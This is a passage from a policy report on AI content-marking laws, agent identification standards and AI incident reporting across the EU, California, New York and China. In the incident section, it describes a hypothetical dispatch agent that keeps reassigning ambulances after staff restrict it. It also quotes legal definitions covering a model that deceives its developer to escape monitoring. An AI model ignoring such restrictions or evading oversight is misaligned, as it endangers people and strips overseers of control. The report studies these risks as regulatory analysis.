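The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority over systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would normally supervise ChatGPT, whereas a national authority would supervise a small firm that builds an image app on someone else's model. This reduces the risk that 27 countries treat the same large developer differently, but small developers may still face uneven enforcement.

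When the extension ended on 2 December, Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties until a company complies. It must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that there was a breach, and it can close a case by accepting binding commitments. No fine for missing marks was publicly known by 5 December, only three days after the extension ended.

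A more basic limitation is that Article 50(2) applies to the company that generates an image, and does not require a social network to preserve the mark or show it to anyone. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, only lists marking deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks. Most records are lost when people upload the files, so the public could still see an unlabelled image even if the developer complied fully with Article 50(2).

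### California's staggered dates

California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, was due to start on 1 January 2026. An amendment in October 2025 moved that date to 2 August and added duties for other companies on later dates:

1. From 2 August 2026, a provider whose system has more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio. The mark identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item. The provider must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool.
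2. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, let users inspect it and not knowingly remove it. Websites that host AI systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required marks.
3. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let users embed provenance data in what they capture, and embed it by default where technically feasible.

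This order makes sense, since platforms will have something to read when their duty begins. That duty, which starts in 2027, also addresses the upload problem that Article 50(2) leaves open. But the law does not specify a format, so platforms could agree to read the C2PA's records and still miss the notice of a developer that puts it in older metadata, as Meta did in the March audit.

California's threshold of a million users spares small firms the cost of compliance but leaves an obvious gap for anyone who wants an unmarked fake. The EU and China have no such exemption from marking. California's penalties are also lower, at $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, ignoring the law for a year would cost about $1.8 million. That could hurt a small company but would hardly matter to the largest developers, which probably care more about a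 public lawsuit.

The EU's rules for existing systems were due to start on 2 August, the same day as California's, until the EU delayed them by four months. A generator popular in both places still had to mark images for Californians from 2 August. Providers that used the same marks everywhere therefore gained little from the delay, except for text, which California's law doesn't cover.

### Did the EU's guidance arrive too late?

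The code came out 53 days before 2 August. Guidelines on who and what Article 50 covers followed on 20 July, which William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) described as less than a fortnight before the duties applied. By then the European Commission had approved only their content, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that they would become applicable only after formal adoption in every EU language. The extension entered into force on 27 July, six days before the date it changed.

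The Commission answered complaints about the code by saying that the code's publication date did not change the legal deadline. It added that companies did not have to mark content made available before 2 August.

The guidance came late, but probably not too late for large developers. The law's wording had been settled for two years, and the code's first draft, in December 2025, already called for several layers of marking. By May 2026 OpenAI and Google had both layers. A small company starting in June with neither was in a much harder position. It could buy a marking service, which the code permits, but it would have had to join a queue if it wanted the C2PA to certify its own product.

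The extension helped firms with existing systems, which had 175 days between the final code and 2 December, almost the same as the 171 days Chinese firms had between the final rules and their start date. But the Chinese firms had a more definite task because their standard gave the exact field to write. According to the EU's code, metadata standards need further work, and standards are still needed for watermarks and the software that reads them. Without those standards, two companies can both add good watermarks that a third company's detector cannot read. More time would have solved this only if somebody had used it to agree on a format.

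India allowed far less time. Its government published binding rules on synthetic media on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They require a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social platforms must also ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and check their answers. The government had published a draft in October 2025, but the final version differed in important ways, such as dropping a requirement that the label cover at least a tenth of an image. Ten days is too short to build and test a marking system. Such a deadline can make companies turn on tools they already have, but companies without them will miss it or add something crude.

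### What has changed in the content?

The best baseline for generators is a 2025 study by Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found that only a minority of 50 widely used AI image systems had adequate machine-readable marking. For published content, the March 2026 audit of platforms and the IPTC's checks of news sites can serve as baselines. All of these predate the EU and Californian deadlines.

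The clearest evidence from after 2 August concerns detectors. California's law requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free one, so any provider of that size that Indicator and WITNESS found without a public detector in August appears to have missed the state's deadline. These providers had not necessarily broken EU law yet, because the extension for existing systems also covers the duty to make output detectable.

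The deadlines deserve credit for the signatures on the code, since the code would not have existed without Article 50. Their effect on the products is less certain. OpenAI adopted a second layer of marking after the code's first draft called for one, but it had other reasons to make its images traceable, including public anger over fakes. In China, platforms clearly added labelling functions because of the rules, but the published enforcement figures don't show how often those functions work.

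Researchers could measure the EU deadline's effect fairly easily by generating images with the same 50 systems and checking the original files for both layers of marking. Repeating the March audit would instead test whether platforms read the marks. It would be worth repeating before and after 1 January 2027, California's deadline for platforms.

### One image under three sets of rules

A company that sells in California, the EU and China can put every hidden mark in the same file. A C2PA manifest can hold the details that California requires and serve as the EU code's signed layer, while an invisible watermark provides the code's second layer. The same file can also include the Chinese AIGC field. Using the same hidden marks everywhere is usually simpler than varying them, because a provider can't know where an image will end up. Faegre Drinker notes that the EU's rules also apply to American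 businesses whose AI output reaches users in the EU.

Customers notice visible labels and many would rather not have them, so a company has a reason to show them only where the law requires it. This is easy for companies that run separate products in different markets, such as ByteDance, which runs Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere.

The hidden marks can also interfere with one another. A C2PA signature normally covers the rest of the file, including other metadata, so the generator has to write the AIGC field before it signs. When someone uploads the image to a Chinese platform, the law requires the platform to add its own details to the metadata, and a later C2PA check will then flag the file as altered. The platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest that records its addition, but the Chinese standard doesn't require it to. Excluding the AIGC field from the signature's check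 would also prevent the problem, but it would leave the field open to tampering.

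## How could AI agents come to identify themselves in a common way?

A website may need to know much more about an AI agent than about an image, which only has to identify the tool that made it. Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy a train ticket to Lyon on Friday for no more than €90. When the agent opens the railway's website, the railway might have five questions, and it would need more than one technique to answer them all.

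| The railway's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this software or a person? | A signature, if the agent signs its requests; otherwise a guess from its behaviour |
| Which agent is it? | A signed web request |
| Who operates it? | A registry of agents, or the web domain that publishes the agent's keys |
| Whom does it represent? | Delegated authorisation, such as a login that Ana approves |
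| What may it do? | The permissions Ana approved, or a signed payment mandate |

The railway rarely needs all five answers. It can show a timetable to an agent it knows nothing about, but before it sells a ticket it will want evidence that Ana agreed to the purchase, since she might dispute the charge. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent is authorized without learning who authorized it.

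### How an agent signs a request

Websites have usually recognised programs by a name in the request, which any program can copy, or by their network address, which cloud customers share and pass on. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that is much harder to fake. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, proposed it in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is now developing it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

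1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other in a file on its own web domain.
2. When Ana's agent requests a page from the railway, it signs the request with the secret key. The signature covers the railway's domain name and the address of the key file, and has a creation time and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with the file's address and a code that identifies the key.
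4. The railway's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits.
5. If the signature matches, the railway can treat the file's address as the agent's identifier, and can admit, slow down or block that agent.

Because the identifier is the address and not the key, websites still recognise an operator that replaces its keys.

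A valid signature proves only that someone with a published key signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised it to buy a ticket. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use the same identity, so the signature does not show that an AI model is involved either.

The minimum signature also protects purchases poorly. If it covers only the railway's domain name, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the railway until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of at most 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute, partly because it does not check whether a signature has been used before. An agent that buys things should also sign the page address and the contents of the order, which the draft allows but does not require. An operator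 also cannot revoke a stolen key. It can delete the key from the file, but websites may accept it until their saved copies expire.

A railway that has never heard of the operator learns little from the address of a key file. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator can give details such as its name and contacts, and a registry that helps websites find these cards. Operators write their own cards, so a listing is only as reliable as the checks done on it.

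The working group adopted the main draft on 1 September 2026, although its planners had hoped to have specifications ready by April. Companies started using the method long before that. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, so the signature alone can't distinguish one customer's agent from another's. Google calls its signing experimental and signs only some of its agent's requests.

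*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT's agent was signing. Six imitated a person using Chrome from a home or local connection, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. The count of signers is already out of date because Google published its guidance on signing later, in May 2026, but a handful of large companies still account for most of the known signers.

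### How Ana gives the agent permission

Signing a request does not give the agent access to Ana's railway account. She could give it her password, but then it could do anything she can, and the railway could not tell it from her. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, avoids this by letting her approve limited access for the agent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside systems, uses OAuth for services that need authorisation. If the railway offered ticket sales through MCP, it would refuse the agent's first request and direct Ana to a login page. She would log in and approve ticket purchases. The agent would then receive a token, a temporary code that represents this permission, and send it with each later request.

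MCP is already in wide use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes a new version from July 2026 that makes MCP easier to run on many servers. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and the permissions are often broad. A token might let the agent buy tickets without recording that Ana wanted one ticket for under €90.

MCP also requires the railway to build a separate service for software. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a token that an agent could send to an ordinary website. The token would link the agent to a user's existing subscription without revealing the user's name. Websites could adopt the token one at a time, since those that did not recognise it could ignore it.

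### How a bank could check the purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting companies, deals with the €90 limit. Ana signs a mandate, a digital statement of what she wants to buy and on what conditions. If she is present at checkout, she signs the exact basket. If the agent buys the ticket later on its own, the seller and the bank can compare the purchase with her earlier instructions. This would help settle a dispute, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from misunderstanding what she wanted.

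Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, focuses more on whether a shop should trust the agent at all. It builds on Web Bot Auth, and its signature lets the railway confirm that the agent belongs to Visa's programme and see whether it has come to browse or to pay. The agent can also pass on details that help the railway recognise Ana as an existing customer. Mastercard also built its Agent Pay system on Web Bot Auth and, with Rabobank, completed what Rijo describes as the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

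Permissions that last for weeks or months are harder. If Ana gave her agent €200 a month for travel, a railway would need to know how much the agent had already spent elsewhere. In September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework for such cases. It would create shared records of what a consumer had authorised, and shops and banks could look up and update them. EMVCo presents these records as an addition to signed proofs such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the open standard covered in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

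### What NIST and the OpenID Foundation add

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards and has no payment product to sell, published a white paper on agents in October 2025. It found that existing methods of identifying agents work reasonably well within one organisation, but less well when an agent crosses between organisations or hands part of a task to another agent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an even earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, NIST asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The paper does not offer a standard that companies could adopt. NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600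 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

| Work | Status in early December 2026 | Known users or supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | IETF working-group draft, already in commercial use | OpenAI, Amazon and Google sign at least some requests; Cloudflare checks them |
| MCP authorisation | Published and optional | AI applications and the services they connect to |
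| Agent Payments Protocol | Published specification | More than 60 companies at launch |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Launched in October 2025 | Visa and Cloudflare |
| EMVCo framework | Draft; comments closed on 30 September | None yet |
| NIST concept paper | Comments closed on 2 April | None; it is not a standard |

### Is the field ready for a common date?

New efforts were still appearing in the autumn of 2026. Five began or published plans in under twelve weeks:

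- In August, about two dozen companies, including Visa and Mastercard, formed a group to standardise authorisation for agents' payments, as Adams (2026) reported in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*.
- On 1 September, EMVCo released its draft framework.
- On 10 September, The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reported a joint plan to identify and verify shopping agents.
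- In October, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).
- On 5 November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposed a collaborative approach to identifying and managing agents. It includes a coalition, whose members it did not name, to take work on delegation to standards bodies.

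Not all of these compete. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication than one might expect between two of the main internet standards bodies. Visa and Mastercard also part-own EMVCo, so they are involved in three of the five and could bring them together. But PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for a single protocol to win, because that probably won't happen.

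At an IETF meeting in November, engineers were also still discussing whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If Ana's agent starts a second agent to compare fares, it is unclear whether the railway should see one identity or two. If companies agreed now on a date for proving delegation, they might all adopt a method that leaves this unresolved.

Request signing is much closer to ready. Once the IETF has settled the format, the companies that host large numbers of agents could each announce a date from which they will sign every request. Websites would need to accept two forms of the signer's address for a while, because some systems still send the older one. The draft already allows this. A test period could then show whether the main verifiers accept every signer's requests, including after a signer changes its keys.

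### Who could insist on identification?

Browsers could reject every new certificate that lacked a receipt, but a website cannot reject every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Gatekeepers can require signatures only where they know they are dealing with software, or in exchange for something that agents want.

Cloudflare is in a strong position to do this. More than half of the traffic to sites on its network is automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), and it can check signatures for all those sites. In July 2025 it began testing a system that lets a site charge AI crawlers, which collect web pages for AI companies, and a site has to know whose crawler it is charging. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reported that Cloudflare was extending paid access to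 other software in August, with identification optional. Cloudflare's customers can also block some agents only on pages with advertising, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

Card networks could refuse payments from agents outside their programmes, or make the agent's operator bear the loss from a disputed purchase. Either rule would work only for agents that identified themselves as agents, because one that typed Ana's card number into an ordinary checkout page would look like Ana to the network.

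Large websites can block agents by technical means, but the law helps them less than they expected. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, but a federal appeals court overturned it in August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place in September.

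The decision was preliminary and did not stop Amazon from blocking agents itself. It may still weaken the incentive to sign, because signed agents were already easier to block and websites now have one fewer legal threat to use against unsigned ones.

### Would users lose their anonymity?

Flanagan worries about what a person's agents could collectively reveal about them. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip. An agent's instructions might also show that the person has a medical condition and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Companies could combine this information from separate services if they exchange identifiers that link an agent's activities to its user.

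Web Bot Auth avoids much of this risk if operators follow Meunier and Major's advice to use keys that represent a company or a role and to avoid keys tied to a person. Ana's agent would then present the same identity to the railway as every other user's agent on that platform. This protects her less if she runs an open-source agent on her own computer and signs with a key from her own domain, because only she uses that key.

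Website operators, however, have reasons to want a more specific identifier. If one customer of a popular agent commits fraud, a site that receives only the shared identity has to block everyone or no one. Cloudflare now offers a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. How much such a code reduces privacy depends on how many websites receive the same one. If each website receives a different code for Ana, the railway can ban her but can't use the code to match its records with her hotel's. If they all receive the same code, they can track her across the web.

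### Would small developers need a gatekeeper's approval?

Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any website can use it to check signatures without a prior agreement. The working group's planners also wanted to avoid new "choke points" for programs other than browsers. But a valid signature from an unknown developer may achieve nothing, because a website has no reason to trust that developer. Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, compares the signature to a passport that is useful only where someone accepts it.

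Cloudflare's lists of approved bots and agents are therefore valuable. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, objects that developers have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic to be listed, and that Cloudflare removes those whose traffic drops off. The traffic requirement is a particular problem for new open-source projects, which may struggle to attract users until websites admit them. Cloudflare also helped to write the standard and sells tools that block agents, so it has a commercial interest in which agents are approved.

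A small developer can run its agent on a larger platform that signs its requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category for this arrangement, in which users direct the agents. The developer then depends on the platform, and may lose access if another customer misbehaves. It would be fairer to let several independent registries list agents under published criteria, with a right of appeal and no minimum traffic requirement. Websites would still choose which registries to trust, but no single company could exclude a developer from most of the web.

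### What if malicious agents simply do not sign?

Dishonest operators won't identify their agents, or they will sign under a new domain each time a site blocks the last one. Meunier and Major accept this and aim their protocol at honest operators who want websites to recognise them. *FP-Agent* (2026) calls voluntary systems ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves, and studies fingerprinting, which recognises an agent from technical and behavioural traces. Fingerprinting doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but it can make mistakes. For example, it might classify a person who uses unusual software as an agent.

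Signing still helps a website treat honest agents better. A presentation on Google's reCAPTCHA at an IETF meeting in 2025 described legitimate agents as "guilty by association", because anti-abuse systems look for automation of any kind. A site that recognises a signed agent can exempt it from those checks and concentrate on other visitors, though it shouldn't assume they are malicious, since most unsigned requests from people are harmless. Cloudflare similarly says that sites have both "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and should pay attention to what a visitor does.

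An operator could protect its agent's name from impersonators by signing every request the agent makes and announcing that it does, even if few other operators sign theirs. If OpenAI announces that ChatGPT's agent signs every request, a website can reject unsigned requests made in that agent's name, as Ozment and Schechter proposed for email. Websites can't yet do this for Google's agent, because an unsigned request might be genuine. Each operator could move from signing some requests to signing all of them without waiting for the rest of the industry or for an agreement on how to prove whom an agent represents.

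## Could AI incidents be reported in one format from one date?

Unlike signing an agent's requests, reporting incidents in a common format does little good until other companies do it too. Governments have begun to require reports, but not in a common format. From January 2027, a large AI developer may have to report incidents to authorities in the EU, California and New York, under different deadlines and partly different definitions.

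A common system for reporting incidents has to settle five things:

- what counts as an incident;
- which facts a report must contain;
- when the clock starts and how long a company has;
- who receives the report;
- what the public gets to see.

The list of facts to report is the only part that is strictly a matter of format. The rest usually depends on law, so companies and regulators could agree on a common list long before they agree on anything else.

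### The OECD's 29 fields

The best-known proposal comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that develops shared policy standards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including a public archive called the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. It keeps ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four systems and adds 19 to fill gaps.

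Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, the person submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The 22 optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it.

It is surprising that these fields are optional, because a report without them can't help anyone find a fault in a particular product. The OECD probably made them optional so that anyone could report, including a victim who doesn't know which model was behind a chatbot. A developer does know, so a format for companies should make these fields mandatory, which the framework allows authorities to do.

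Many fields provide a list of answers to choose from, which makes reports easier to count. The severity field, for example, runs from "hazard" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so the framework covers near misses. The framework also sets no minimum level of harm, so a minor injury or a breach of intellectual property rights can be an incident.

The framework is not binding. Perset and colleagues argued in March 2025 that countries should align their reports before setting up national schemes, because aligning them afterwards would be costly. That opportunity has partly passed, since within seven months the EU had a code with nine items of its own and California had a law with four. The European Commission did seek alignment with the OECD when it drafted a separate template for high-risk AI systems.

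### What the EU, California and New York require

| | EU code for general-purpose models | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for the underlying legal duty | Probably little effect before December 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
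| Trigger | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Serious harm | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

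The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough. The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act's reporting duty applies to any company with a model in this class.

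Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Latham & Watkins expected the Commission's guidance on it to apply from 2 August 2026. But the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but the postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce Article 73 before those rules apply.

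California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. To be catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
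3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word. It differs from California's law mainly in its deadline, which requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one has. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators won the stricter version, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

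The New York Act places the reporting duty on every frontier developer, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties. The law firm Davis Polk, however, describes the duty as one for large developers.

### One death under four sets of rules

Suppose an ambulance service in Ghent uses a dispatch agent that a small software firm built on a large American developer's model. On Monday 1 March 2027, staff restrict the agent to giving advice, but it keeps reassigning ambulances, and a patient dies waiting for one. At noon on Wednesday 3 March, the developer sees logs that give it good reason to believe its model kept acting despite the restriction. Its engineers confirm this a week later. The developer has signed the EU code, and both state laws cover the model.

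If this is a "loss of control", the developer's New York report is due by noon on Saturday 6 March and its EU report on 13 March. Its Californian report is due on 18 March if it "discovered" the incident when it saw the logs, or on 25 March if it did so only when it confirmed the incident. If the agent was still moving ambulances on 3 March, New York and California would also require the developer to send a warning within 24 hours to an authority that could act on it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this warning would not replace the New York report. The software firm would not have to report under Article 73 until the rules for such systems apply. It would then have up to ten days to tell the Belgian authority about a death.

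Neither state's law defines loss of control, though an ignored switch is a good candidate. If the agent had followed its instructions but misjudged the urgency of the call, one death would probably not count in California or New York, but the EU code would still require a report.

A company can't comply everywhere by following the strictest rules, because no one set of rules is strictest in every case. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the EU code would require a report within five days, but neither state would require one. If a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, and this showed a much greater catastrophic risk but caused no harm, both states would require a report. Under the EU code it would probably be a near miss, which a company has to mention only if it appears connected to a serious incident.

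The contents of the reports are easier to reconcile.

| Fact about the Ghent incident | OECD framework | EU code | California and New York | Can software fill it in from one master record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Optional | Start and end | Required | Yes |
| Model involved | Optional | Required | No separate field | Yes |
| What happened | Required | Chain of events | Short, plain statement | Mostly, though someone should check the summary |
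| Harm | Type and severity | Harm and victims | No separate field | Partly, because severity needs judgement |
| Why the law applies | No field | No separate field | Required | No |
| Whether it arose from the developer's internal use | No field | No field | Required | Yes, if the company recorded it |
| Root cause | No separate field | Required by the final report | No field | No, someone has to investigate |

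California and New York ask for the same four things, so one form could already serve both. But a Californian report couldn't simply be converted into an EU one, because it may contain nothing about the victim, the model version or the cause. Someone has to supply those facts when the report is first written. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants providers to log relevant information continuously, because evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten. Without those logs, a provider may be unable to complete the report, however good the template is.

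### What banks' incident reports can teach AI companies

An international bank that suffers a computer failure may have to report it to several regulators on different forms. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, published a common format for such reports, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It has fields for who is reporting, what happened, what the effects were and how the incident ended. Many fields are optional, and a machine-readable version allows banks' software to produce the reports.

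FIRE does not set a common threshold or deadline, and each regulator decides how much of it to use. That made it easier for countries with different laws to accept. But FIRE changes nothing for a bank until its regulators adopt it. British regulators took the draft into account in reporting rules they proposed in December 2024.

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required about twenty types of financial firm to report major technology incidents using the same definitions, template and deadlines. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access to the firm's systems that could lead to data loss or meets at least two other criteria, such as affecting more than a tenth of the service's clients or costing over €100,000. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and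 normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

DORA shows that thousands of firms can start reporting in one format on one date if a law requires it. However, the EU published the final forms in its Official Journal on 20 February 2025, five weeks after the reporting duty began. Near-final drafts had been public since July 2024.

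There is little public evidence on how much time either system has saved or added. DORA removed some duplication by replacing a separate incident report under payments law. But a bank that loses customers' personal data may still have to notify a data protection authority on another form. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several laws, including DORA, which suggests that duplicate filing was still a significant burden.

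AI regulators would find it hard to copy DORA's thresholds because loss of control can't be counted the way a bank counts clients and hours of downtime. Mengesha similarly says that AI harms in general often don't fit into clear categories.

FIRE is therefore the better model to start from. Developers could agree to keep one master record for each incident, containing all the facts that the EU and the two states require, and to start on the same day. Software could then produce most of each report from that record. The legal duties would keep their own triggers and start dates.

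A federal standard could make incident reporting in California and New York more alike, because both states can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of their own reporting duty. New York would still require a copy of each report, while the California section reproduced by Counsel Stack does not. Davis Polk noted that no such federal standard existed when New York finalised its law, and Congress had not passed the proposals for one by December 2026.

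### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that reports an incident risks bad publicity, a lawsuit and closer attention from regulators. If it says nothing, it may never be found out. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Since a large developer has revenue above $500 million, a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. An incident that threatened a product launch could easily cost more than the fine.

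If the reporting period starts only when a company has established that an incident occurred, the company has a reason to investigate slowly. New York's "reasonable belief" test removes much of that incentive. It will also produce some mistaken reports, which is acceptable if regulators treat early reports as provisional. Both states let developers amend their reports.

Companies will report more readily if a report can't easily be used against them. According to act legal, the Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident to be an admission of wrongdoing, but it is unclear whether this will hold in practice.

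Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report safety problems, including near misses, confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. The AI industry could adopt a similar channel for near misses, alongside mandatory reports of serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and considers how voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds can work together.

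### Confidential reports and people who speak up

Incident reports in both states are exempt from public-records requests. California officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, but even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Some secrecy is necessary. One of the OECD's optional fields is for steps to reproduce an incident, and publishing those steps could teach attackers how to cause another.

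But secrecy can keep a warning from other developers. If the Ghent agent ignored its switch because of a widely used training method, competitors would need to know within days. Neither state law requires the authorities to tell them. A common format could separate restricted details from a short technical warning that regulators could circulate without naming the company.

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has failed to report. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to certain authorities or responsible colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the law's high threshold of harm and its lack of protection for outside evaluators, who may test a model before the public sees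 it.

New York's Act has no whistleblower protections, though anyone can report an incident to the state. In the EU, the general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act, and the code of practice discourages retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

### When will there be figures?

No official totals under any of these laws were known by 5 December 2026. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. That report will contain only anonymised and combined information. New York's first report is due a year later.

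The Californian figures may be hard to interpret. Few companies train models above the threshold, and most harm from AI will not meet the definition of a critical incident. A total of zero could mean that no such incident occurred or that nobody reported one. If only one or two are reported, the office may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying the company.

For now, most public counts of AI incidents come from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more attention from journalists. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has the same weakness because it also relies on news reports, although the OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly.

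### Reports between governments

Governments may also need to warn one another. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear what would count as an incident or how quickly either side would have to report one. China is not a member of the OECD, so the two governments can't assume that the OECD's definitions apply.

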